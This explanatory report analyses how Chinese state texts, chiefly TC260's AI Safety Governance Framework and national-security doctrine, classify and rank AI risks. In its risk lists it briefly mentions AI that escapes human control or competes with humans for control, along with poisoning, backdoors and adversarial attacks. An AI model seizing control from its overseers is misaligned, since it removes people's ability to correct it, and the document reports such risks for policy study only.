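# How Chinese state documents classify and rank the risks of artificial intelligence

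## Who writes China's AI risk documents and what force they have

The Chinese state describes the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in two kinds of documents. Communist Party and government documents on national security treat AI as one field among many. The AI Safety Governance Framework, from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, covers only AI. It sorts a long list of risks into categories and pairs them with countermeasures. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024, most recently version 3.0 in September 2026.

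These texts differ in authority. A speech by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, sets the political direction for every official but is not law. A regulation from the internet regulator can require a company to register and test a model before launch. The framework is not binding. English-language coverage tends to blur these differences. For instance, the editor's note to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", but the document's cover names only TC260.

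### The institutions

Some of the relevant bodies formally belong to the Party, some to the state and some to both. Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the Party holds the real political power in every case, either through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state organisations. Party commissions give direction and approval, and the ministries and agencies below them write almost all of the rules.

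The Party's National Security Commission is the highest of these commissions on security. Xi has chaired it since the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, set it up in January 2014. At its first meeting that April, he presented what became the holistic national security concept, a doctrine that treats security in many fields as one whole. The doctrine's foundation is political security, which in Chinese usage means the security of Communist Party rule and the socialist system. The commission does not disclose its size or staffing, and often the only news of its meetings comes from summaries on local Party websites.

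The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and AI. It is also the office of another Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The CAC has led the writing of China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. For most of the past five years, according to Sheehan, it was mainly concerned with the political risk that AI might upset existing controls on what people can read and post. It has turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of more autonomous systems only in the last two years or so. The CAC also guides the drafting of the framework, so some of its older concerns are likely to appear there.

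National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) formally belongs to the standards system. The Standardization Administration formed it, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). However, Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count it among the organisations under the CAC. The preface to version 3.0 of the framework credits the CAC with guiding the work. TC260's new working group on AI safety and security, WG9, leads the drafting of many of the standards that follow from the framework. CNCERT, the country's cybersecurity emergency response centre, is also under the CAC and had a large part in version 2.0.

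The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's AI regulations. A think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), does much of the ministry's technical work, and it tests and certifies AI systems. Observers often take CAICT's opinions for the ministry's own, but the Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the ministry's leadership had not yet issued a policy itself. The same caution applies to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance that offers companies a plan of action. The report is better evidence of what technical advisers think than of what the state has decided.

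The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, is also involved in AI policy. After ChatGPT's debut, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across ministries. The government has not announced this role, and outsiders do not know how well the coordination works.

### From speeches to guidance

Leaders' speeches and Party decisions carry the most authority. In July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control" (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Two months later TC260 ended the last of its five governance principles in version 3.0 with the same demand. The committee had already advised users in key sectors in 2024 to keep AI systems under human control, but the phrase now has Xi's authority behind it.

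The force of articles by ministers and in Party journals is harder to judge. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could come to threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but adds that some may read the article as the journal's own opinion and not a shift in policy. Both readings are reasonable. Such an article shows that a view is acceptable at a high level, but not that anyone must act on it.

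Laws come next, and the national legislature passes them. The National Security Law of 2015 and the Cybersecurity Law both bear on AI, and the Chambers legal guide calls the latter the backbone of content governance. China has no comprehensive AI law, but a senior Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that it was speeding up research into one.

Administrative measures rank below the laws. The CAC and the ministries issue them, usually jointly, and they bind companies. Most of China's AI regulation takes this form. The State Council, China's cabinet, has issued the big development plans, such as the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" initiative, whose main purpose is to spread the technology.

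National standards are the next level down. Committees such as TC260 draft them, and the state's market regulator (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration (SAC) issue them. Some are mandatory and others only recommended. One example is *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (SAMR and SAC, 2024), which appeared on TC260's website as a draft for public comment.

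The framework ranks lower than any of these. DataGuidance's *China*, an overview of version 1.0, describes it as neither a law or regulation nor a national standard. The CAC's notice on version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document" of TC260. Version 3.0 has no higher status. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that it was not mandatory, but he also called it a yardstick that regulators can use to assess a company (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Firms therefore have good reason to follow the framework even though they cannot be in breach of it.

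### How guidance becomes a rule

The labelling of AI-generated content moved from non-binding guidance to binding rules in about two years. TC260 issued a practice guide on how to mark such content in August 2023, according to a list of instruments from the law firm HSF Kramer. Practice guides are technical documents with no binding force. In September 2024 TC260 called for standards and regulations on labelling in version 1.0 of the framework. Binding measures from the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator took effect on 1 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and a mandatory national standard now accompanies them. The process began before the framework existed, so the framework did not start it.

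The framework's influence on later standards is easier to trace. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading, which assigns AI applications to levels that determine how strictly to manage them. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, and expect the Chinese system to turn guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

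Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, is more skeptical. It argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and uses TC260's yearly updates to maintain its influence. The two accounts are compatible, because technical standards can multiply while new regulation slows. A risk's appearance in the framework is therefore weak evidence of whether companies will face obligations, and a call to draft a standard on that risk is better evidence.

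Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 writes mostly for a domestic audience, although it presents version 1.0 as a way of implementing China's Global AI Governance Initiative and each version has an official English text. If diplomacy were the main purpose, the list of risks would be a poor guide to what officials worry about at home. Sheehan and Singer point to the standards that have followed, and to the release of version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event the week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China launched a different AI initiative. Their argument concerns version 2.0, but version 3.0 came out at the same annual event.

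### The three versions and their drafters

TC260 released all three versions during China's annual cybersecurity week. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024 at the main forum in Guangzhou, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 at that year's main forum, and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening ceremony in Jinan.

The organiser of the drafting has changed between versions. TC260 led the work on version 1.0 and gathered comments from across the AI field. The CAC's notice for version 2.0 names CNCERT as the organiser, working with AI institutions, research institutes and companies; the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) again names TC260 as the organiser, and lists the China Cyberspace Research Institute, the CAC's own data and technology support centre, and unnamed institutes and companies as participants. CNCERT is not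 named, though it may well be among the unnamed participants. The CAC guided all three versions and outside experts supplied much of the content, so the framework is best read as the consensus of a technical community that the regulator was willing to publish.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title of the framework contains the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English separates protection against accidents from protection against enemies, at least roughly. Chinese does not have to, and a translator must choose each time. The sentence that opens the first section of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses the word five times. The principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) run closely parallel, and the committee's own English text of them shows how the single word splits:

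| Chinese phrase in 3.0 | Literal meaning | TC260's English for the parallel phrase in 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 安全观 | outlook on *anquan* | "sustainable security" |
| 发展和安全并重 | equal weight for development and *anquan* | "equal emphasis on development and security" |
| 安全风险 | *anquan* risks | "AI safety risks" |
| 安全责任 | *anquan* responsibilities | "responsibilities for AI safety" |
| 安全、可靠 | *anquan* and reliable | "safe, reliable" |

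Translators render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". Xinhua's 2024 English report called the document a "security governance framework", while TC260 uses "safety". "Safety" can mislead English readers, for whom "AI safety" suggests malfunctioning or uncontrollable systems. In version 1.0, the "inherent safety risks" of AI include the danger that foreign export controls cut off China's supply of chips, and the risks of "content safety" include threats to ideological security. Neither phrase is a mistranslation, because *anquan* covers all of these risks.

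Some other terms recur in these documents. An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out tasks with tools, as well as answer questions. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter; Chinese texts usually call such models "open-source". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although TC260's list omits radiological weapons and adds missiles.

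### The question of a ranked list

Some governments publish a national risk register, a list of dangers that officials usually score by likelihood and impact. None of the Chinese documents described above is a risk register, so readers have to infer the state's priorities on AI from the texts. China may still have a register, since a ministry could publish one for other hazards or the National Security Commission could keep one private.

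The order of risks in TC260's framework gives little indication of which ones officials consider most serious. The framework sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology itself, in its use, or in its wider effects on society. The version 1.0 list ends with AI that tries to seize control from humans, which is far from the mildest risk. Risk grading compares applications with one another, so it also leaves open whether, say, fraud matters more than weapons knowledge. Sheehan and Singer, who counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, treated the Party's priorities among them as an open question and looked for an answer in the binding rules, which have been driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content. Rules are the firmest evidence available, because they require effort from the state and cost companies money. But they lag behind officials' concerns, so a danger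 that officials began to take seriously last year may so far appear only in speeches and guidance.

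## What the holistic national security concept covers and where AI stands in it

*China's National Security in the New Era*, a Chinese government white paper of May 2025, explains at length the holistic national security concept, Xi's doctrine of 2014. It describes the concept as the first strategic theory in the history of the People's Republic to become the guiding principle of national security work. The doctrine does not rank AI risks, but it puts one kind of security above the others, and officials who write about AI as a security matter work within that order.

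In the doctrine's core formula, the people's security is the purpose of national security, political security is its foundation, and national interests are its criterion. A longer version adds economic security as the base; military, technological, cultural and public security as safeguards; and international security as a support.

In the white paper, the government calls political security the "lifeline" of national security. This could sometimes clash with the stated purpose, since measures that protect the Party's rule do not always protect the public. The government responds that the Party, the people and the country are "an inseparable whole", and that without political security China would fragment and nobody could guarantee the people's long-term interests. When the two aims conflict, this reasoning favours political security. So does the criterion of national interests, because the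 official list of core interests puts state power first and the people's wellbeing after sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity.

The white paper instructs officials to plan security in every other field from the standpoint of political security, and to stop nonpolitical risks from turning into political ones. It also instructs them to give priority to systemic risks that could delay or derail "national rejuvenation", the Party's term for restoring China's strength and standing. Neither instruction mentions AI, but they suggest that an AI problem will become a priority sooner if officials believe it could endanger Party rule or the country's overall development than if it harms only individual users.

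### The list of fields and when AI joined it

In 2014 Xi named eleven fields of security: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. AI was not among them. The white paper lists twenty. It keeps ten of the original eleven, replaces information with cyberspace, and adds nine: AI, data, biology, finance, food, China's interests abroad, outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions. The list is open-ended, since the Chinese text closes it with a word for "and so on" and the government notes that the scope changes as the country develops.

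AI therefore joined the list at some point between April 2014 and May 2025. A more exact date is hard to give because the list has no dates and names no source document for any addition. The white paper provides only a latest possible date, since the government presents the twenty fields as a description of existing doctrine. The National Security Commission discussed the security of AI at a meeting in May 2023, but the formal addition could have come before or after that.

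AI comes second to last on the official list, probably more because it was added late than because of its importance. Its separate entry is a better sign of its importance, since the list already included science and technology, cyberspace and data, and most AI problems would fit under one of those.

### A field to secure, a source of risk and a tool

Chinese security texts describe AI as a field that the state has to secure, a technology that raises risks in other fields, or a tool that the security services use. The phrase "AI security" can refer to any of these roles, and the differences matter because each role has its own remedy.

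Chip supply is a good example of AI as a field to secure. The danger is that China might be unable to build advanced AI, or might lose access to what it needs to run it. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software and to build an "autonomously controllable" AI system, according to the translated readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The Chinese text of the white paper acknowledges that other countries still have a hold over some of China's key core technologies, but the official English translation omits that clause. TC260's framework lists the same danger among its supply-chain risks. The remedy for this kind of insecurity is more and faster AI development. That may be one reason Chinese officials find it easy to speak of development and security as a single goal, where people in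 a Western debate would often see a trade-off.

Deepfakes raise the risk in a different field, politics. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, said in September 2026 that hostile forces use faked audio and video, generated text and images, and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, threatening political, institutional and ideological security. A fraudster who imitates a relative's voice on the telephone uses the same technology, but the doctrine ranks damage to political security first. The remedy is to control content and those who spread it, and better AI would help only in part.

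Chinese police use AI as a tool for surveillance. In a February 2025 speech about public order, Xi asked officials to use modern technology to make "social governance" more effective. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), David Cowhig's translation of Chen's article, notes in its introduction that the State Council's "AI+" initiative promotes the use of AI in public safety and law enforcement, among other areas. AI surveillance predates both the speech and the initiative. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) describes near-blanket use of facial, voice and gait recognition to identify and detain people whom the authorities see as threatening, particularly political dissenters and religious minorities.

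The doctrine counts this use of AI as a contribution to security, although it is a danger to the people under surveillance. Chen's article lists six risks, and none of them concerns the police. The most closely related passage covers biased algorithms, the misuse of personal information and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. A list of AI's dangers drawn from Chinese official texts will probably omit police surveillance.

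### From the 2023 commission meeting to the Third Plenum

The National Security Commission discussed AI on 30 May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. The official summary, as quoted by Associated Press, called for "dedicated efforts to safeguard political security", the Party's first concern, and in the same sentence for better security governance of internet data and AI. Later documents typically pair political security with the governance of data and AI in the same way.

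The summary also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". The phrase refers to national security as a whole, and nothing in the quoted passages describes a catastrophe caused by AI. Hundreds of scientists and executives, most prominently in the West, did warn of such a catastrophe on the same day, in a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A Beijing newspaper reported a more specific instruction to assess potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Leaders had already used "safe, reliable, and controllable" at the Politburo's first study session on AI in 2018.

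In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, went beyond urging vigilance and issued a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI quote the call in a collection of expert comments (Webster and Loke, *Forum*, 2025). It is only a clause in a long decision about reform, but it carries the authority of the whole Central Committee.

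### Two Politburo sessions in 2025

The Politburo holds regular study sessions at which an outside expert lectures and Xi then speaks. Two sessions in early 2025 dealt with AI very differently.

The session on 28 February was about the Peaceful China Initiative, a programme for public order and safety. The readout, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS in *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security*, describes the doctrine as the initiative's guiding principle. Xi put political security first. He then called for public safety work to shift from reacting to events to preventing them, and named the areas that needed more work: disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety, cybersecurity and AI security. This list groups AI with ordinary hazards that local officials have to manage, rather than with existential risks. Three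 months later the white paper listed AI as a separate field, so its place in the system was not entirely settled.

On 25 April the subject was AI, and Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xinhua's readout is mostly about research, chips, data, industry and education. In the one paragraph on danger, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities. He asked for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The readout mentions neither the holistic concept nor political security, though AI was one item on a list when the leadership met to discuss security.

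Specialists disagreed about how much the April paragraph meant. In Webster and Loke's forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulation to follow soon. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. She found no mention of large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence, and noted that Zheng came from an older branch of the field, computer vision and pattern recognition. Wagner and Zhou's view fell between these two. They thought it was unusual for such a document to spend a whole paragraph on safety, and new for the leadership to call AI risks "unprecedented", but Xi had not specified any risk scenario. In their view, the speech amplified China's existing position rather than changing it.

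The later record mostly supports them. "Monitoring, early warning and emergency response" became a fixed part of official language, and Xi repeated it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. The phrase describes how to respond to danger in general, without identifying the danger.

### The white paper, the Five-Year Plan and the Ministry of State Security

Apart from the list of fields, the white paper's one notable passage on AI groups it with quantum technology and biotechnology as fast-moving technologies that bring "unpredictable risks and challenges" and may even reshape international security. The Foreign Ministry had used almost the same Chinese phrase about AI in October 2023, in the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, China's main diplomatic statement on the subject. The passage confirms that AI belongs in the doctrine but adds little about which risks worry the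 government.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, commits to strengthening the national security system, protecting economic security and improving public safety. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Party's Central Committee also asked for stronger national security capacity in emerging fields, including AI, data, biology, space and the deep sea. It did not specify there which AI risks it had in mind. According to a summary by Caixin (2026), *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理*, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin later asked officials to carry out the plan's reforms of the national security system and, as part of that, to raise the standard of AI governance and defuse AI security risks.

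By the summer of 2026, official writers were citing Xi to give AI a larger place in national security, although his words had hardly changed in three years. In June 2026, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, an article on the theory page of People's Daily, called AI a "key variable" that is redrawing the boundaries of national security. It supported this with an old instruction from Xi, nearly the same sentence that the Beijing newspaper had reported in 2023.

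Chen's article goes furthest in joining the doctrine to AI. It appeared on 13 September 2026 in the magazine of the CAC. His ministry runs China's civilian intelligence service and its secret police. In Cowhig's translation, Chen tells officials to "unwaveringly implement a holistic approach to national security" and, in the next sentence, to speed up a system for preventing and controlling AI security risks. He also describes innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement, so he is not asking for a slower pace. Gelonghui (2026), in *中国国家安全部部长*, reproduced his six risks in Chinese:

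| Risk, in Chen's order | What he has in mind | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, generated text and images, automated accounts that spread rumours | Raises risk in another field |
| Cyberattack and defence | Models that find software flaws and chain attacks together automatically | Raises risk in another field |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies' data mining; Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products | Raises risk in another field |
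| Unbalanced technological development | Entity lists, technology controls, monopolised standards, closed-source ecosystems | Field to secure |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility, laws that lag behind | Raises risk in another field, partly through its own flaws |
| Military affairs | Intelligence analysis, decision support and target recognition in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Tool of armed forces, including rival ones |

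Chen gives more specifics than any of the earlier texts. He says over 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. In discussing cyberattacks, he names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He cites them for their capabilities, as Martin (2026) observes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, and does not allege that anyone has used them against China. In discussing spying and leaks, he also warns about "lobster", an open-source agent tool that became popular in the first half of 2026, because outsiders could take remote control of users' devices.

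This list is only limited evidence of the state's priorities. Political security comes first, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) calls it, more bluntly than the Chinese text, the security of the country's political regime. But a minister writing under this doctrine would put political security first whatever the technology, so a different order would have been more informative. The remaining entries also reflect his ministry's concerns. Hostile actors or foreign governments are behind four of the six risks, and only the passage on social governance is mainly about faults in the technology and in China's own rules. This emphasis can be expected from an intelligence service, and the health or education ministry might have written a different list.

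Chen's remedies aim to protect against AI and to protect China's own AI industry. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster legislation on AI research, use and oversight. It also lists more research on chips and basic software.

### Whether TC260's framework applies the doctrine

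TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework, drafted under the CAC's guidance, the day after Chen's article appeared in the CAC's magazine. Despite these links, there is limited evidence that the framework is a detailed application of the holistic concept to AI.

TC260 begins the principles of both version 1.0 and version 3.0 with a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". Neither version names the holistic concept in its introduction or principles, where one would expect to find it. Chen invokes it in his opening paragraph.

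The four adjectives come from Chinese diplomacy. They appear near the beginning of the Global AI Governance Initiative, followed by the same call to give equal weight to development and security, and TC260 has carried over both phrases. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the initiative, and *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) describes the two as closely tied. The release notice for version 3.0, which Xinhua carried, again gives the initiative as the basis for the two earlier versions and does not mention the holistic concept. Two Chinese academics, Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), also place China's work on AI safety within its diplomacy. Their paper, *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, treats that work as an application of the Global Security Initiative, another of Xi's diplomatic proposals, and discusses the four adjectives one by one.

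Version 3.0 also has a more recent source. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on Xi's speech in July, takes its title from one of the speech's four points, to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable. TC260 adopted this phrase in September as the guiding principle of version 3.0. The principles also include the call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which dates back to the Politburo session of April 2025. The drafters drew on Xi's speeches on AI and gave less prominence to his security doctrine.

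Comparing the principles in versions 1.0 and 3.0 of TC260's framework makes it look even further from the holistic national security concept. Version 1.0, issued in 2024, aimed to "effectively safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests", a stock phrase of national security work that also appears in the white paper and the February 2025 readout. Version 3.0 drops the phrase from the corresponding paragraph and adds the aim of studying commonly agreed rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The order of the interests that call for prompt action also changed. Version 1.0 listed national security first, followed by the public interest and individual rights, while version 3.0 begins with the public's rights and ends with national security and human survival. The new list may simply run from least to most important, so it doesn't establish that national security now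 matters less. But TC260 probably wouldn't have made these edits if it had wanted to advertise its loyalty to the doctrine.

Part of the remaining link is in the doctrine itself. The official account of the holistic concept has a section on international common security, and the white paper places the four adjectives there. On this view, a text that invokes them is using the doctrine's language for international matters. The link is real but loose, since any Chinese document on international cooperation could be tied to the doctrine in the same way.

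The revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, provides a firmer link. Article 3 now requires cybersecurity work to follow the Party's leadership and implement the holistic concept. A new article on AI supports basic research and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan concludes in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* that the doctrine is now the basic guiding principle of cybersecurity law. TC260 drafts cybersecurity standards, so the doctrine governs its field by statute, whether or not its documents mention it. This statutory link applies to version 3.0 but cannot explain version 1.0, which came out before the revision.

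The framework and the doctrine also share some content. Version 1.0 warns of threats to ideological security and of "cognitive warfare", in which AI-generated material is used to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order. Both are matters of political security, which the doctrine ranks first. But the second warning closely follows a passage in the Global AI Governance Initiative that opposes using AI to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries' affairs, so it reached the framework through a diplomatic text.

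On balance, the framework is compatible with the holistic concept and, since 2026, has been subject to a law that invokes it. But it would be an overstatement to say that the framework applies the concept, because TC260 did not organise its risks by the concept's twenty fields, and neither the first version nor the current one opens with political security. The framework and the security texts are therefore partly independent evidence of what the Chinese state fears most, and their agreement on a risk is stronger evidence than if one had been copied from the other.

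### The complaint that others overstretch national security

At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Xinhua's commentary linked this overstretching to artificial barriers to technology and to developing countries' shortage of computing power, data and skilled people. In his article, Chen likewise accused certain countries of restricting technology in the name of national security. The main target is evidently the United States and its export controls on advanced chips.

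China's concept of national security covers twenty fields, from food to the deep sea, and officials can add more. They are also supposed to watch for ordinary problems that might become political. It seems odd for a government with such a broad concept to accuse others of stretching the term.

The government anticipated the objection in the white paper. It says that under its broad notion of security it pursues "neither over-securitization nor absolute security" and aims to safeguard the country's survival and sustainable development. It also says that China takes account of other countries' security while protecting its own, and that no country should pursue its interests at the expense of others. The white paper and Xi's speech use the same Chinese word for overstretching, *fanhua* (泛化), so the government is answering the same charge it levels at others.

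This reply has a reasonable point. Listing many fields under national security does not harm anyone abroad, and most governments worry about food supplies and computer networks, whether or not they classify these as national security issues. If overstretching refers to what a state does to other countries, rather than to how many subjects its security officials discuss, then the doctrine and the complaint are compatible.

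China also restricts technology on security grounds. In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 told developers that AI models and algorithms they provide abroad should comply with export control requirements. Chen wants stronger security reviews and treats the use of foreign AI products as a source of leaks. Such measures may well be justified, and they are narrower than a ban on selling advanced chips to a whole country. But the government gives outsiders no test for telling a legitimate security measure from an overstretched one. It refers only to survival, development and respect for others, and an American official could defend the chip controls in much the same terms.

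## How the framework sorts AI risks

TC260's framework sorts risks mainly by where they come from, though the committee has changed how it does so in each new version. The framework puts the foreign export controls that Xi and Chen complain about in the same class as false output and biased algorithms.

### The three classes

In version 3.0, TC260 bases its classes on three descriptions of AI. As information technology, AI consists of models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, all of which inevitably have defects or weak points. TC260 calls these inherent risks. As a tool for raising productivity, AI is open to careless, excessive or malicious use, and the committee calls the resulting dangers application risks. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, AI affects the structure of society, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even slip out of human control.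 TC260 calls these effects derivative risks. (The official English also says "secondary", for the same Chinese word.)

A medical chatbot could pose all three kinds of risk. If it invents a drug dose, that is an inherent risk. If a fraudster uses it to sell fake cures, that is an application risk. If hospitals rely on it for so long that young doctors never learn to diagnose, that is a derivative risk, which could arise even if the chatbot made no errors and everyone used it honestly.

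Application risks fill about six of the eleven pages on risks in the Chinese text of version 3.0, compared with three for inherent risks and two for derivative ones.

### From risks to measures

The release notice for version 3.0, which Xinhua carried, describes the framework's "core logic" as risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance. The chapter on technical countermeasures has a part for each class of risk. The governance chapter instead has five headings: top-level design, governance capacity, regulatory "sandboxes" (supervised trials that leave room for error), safety management and building consensus.

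TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks and 21 technical measures, paired by heading rather than one by one. Sometimes the remedy for a risk is under a different heading. For instance, one application risk is that people may mistake AI-generated material for the real thing, or that a synthetic face or voice may get past an identity check. The technical measure for this, labeling AI output clearly, appears among the measures for inherent risks. To address the same problem, the governance chapter calls for digital certificates that identify AI services to the public and for standards on visible and hidden labels, which are now mandatory. This is one of the framework's more complete pairings of risks and measures.

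Other risks are paired with measures that address them less directly. Version 1.0 warns that AI may upset the traditional social order, but the two technical measures under the same heading concern preventing discrimination and having emergency controls in key sectors. Neither would do much for someone whose occupation disappears, though TC260, as a cybersecurity committee, can't fairly be expected to have a technical fix for unemployment. In the Chinese text of version 3.0, the countermeasures for derivative risks fill about one page, and those for application risks about three.

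The governance measures apply more broadly. In version 1.0, TC260 asked for a testing system based on risk levels, and for registration of AI systems that exceed a certain capability threshold or are used in particular industries. CCTV News reported that under version 3.0, government departments should concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring, while companies should build safety into every stage from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the China Cyberspace Research Institute, one of the drafting bodies, told the broadcaster that assessment should combine companies' own checks, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

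### Version 1.0: technology and its uses

TC260 divided the 26 risks of version 1.0 evenly between inherent and application risks. The inherent risks come under three headings:

- **Models and algorithms:** reasoning that nobody can explain, bias, weak robustness (poor performance in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), theft or tampering, false output, and adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to fool the model.
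- **Data:** unlawful collection or use, harmful or poisoned training material, careless annotation, and leaks.
- **AI systems:** flaws and backdoors in software tools, attacks on computing infrastructure, and a break in the supply of chips, software or tools.

The application risks come under four headings, which mostly correspond to the area where the harm occurs:

- **Cyberspace:** harmful content, confusion between real and synthetic material, leaks by careless staff, cyberattacks, and flaws that pass from one model to others built on it.
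- **The real world:** accidents in fields such as energy, transport and medicine, help for criminals, and the misuse of technology with both civilian and military uses, including weapons.
- **Cognition:** "information cocoons" and cognitive warfare.
- **Ethics:** discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide", disruption of the social order, and AI that becomes uncontrollable.

The entry on harmful content is broad. TC260 includes false information, discrimination, privacy leaks and infringement of rights, and says they could threaten people's lives and property, national security and ideological security. The entry therefore covers both a chatbot slandering a private person and a Party official's concerns about political doctrine. When a Chinese company reports that it tests for "content safety", an outsider cannot tell from the phrase alone which kind of problem it means.

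The cognitive risks concern what people come to believe. One is the "information cocoon", the usual Chinese term for a filter bubble, in which a service learns a user's preferences and then offers more of the same. TC260 also worries about cognitive warfare, including automated accounts that gain the power to set the agenda online. In practice, this category is hard to separate from content risks, since the same fake video could be harmful content when a model produces it and cognitive warfare when a network of accounts spreads it. The technical measures include better tools to detect AI-generated material and limits on systems that profile users' identities, preferences and ways of thinking.

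The ethics category appears to hold the risks that didn't fit elsewhere, from discrimination against particular groups to a machine that tries to seize control from humans. Its entry on the social order mentions changing "views on employment, fertility, and education" and raises concerns about stability, but does not predict job losses.

### Version 2.0: derivative risks

Version 2.0 kept the framework's overall structure and added derivative risk as a third class, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The change partly reorganised old material, since all three ethics entries in version 1.0 have close counterparts among the derivative risks of version 2.0: amplified bias, the challenge to the social order, and AI that competes with humans for control.

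The third class, derivative risks, dates from version 2.0, published in 2025. In the principles of version 1.0, TC260 identifies risks from two perspectives, "the technology itself and its application", and divides its list of 26 risks to match. The law scholar Wen Yuheng, in his China Daily interview, also credits version 2.0 with adding derivative risks. The newsletter Geopolitechs, however, writes that version 1.0 already had the third class, and gives as examples job displacement, the electricity use of data centres, students' loss of creativity and AI that becomes self-aware. Version 1.0 did mention self-aware AI and, more vaguely, employment, but TC260 classed both as application risks. Electricity use and students' creativity appear only in version 2.0, so Geopolitechs probably attributed content from the later version to the earlier one.

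In version 1.0, TC260 attributed all risks to technical flaws or to misuse, abuse and malicious use. If a company replaces its translators with a reliable model, the lost jobs fit neither category, because the model is not flawed and the company has not misused it. The new third class covers such losses.

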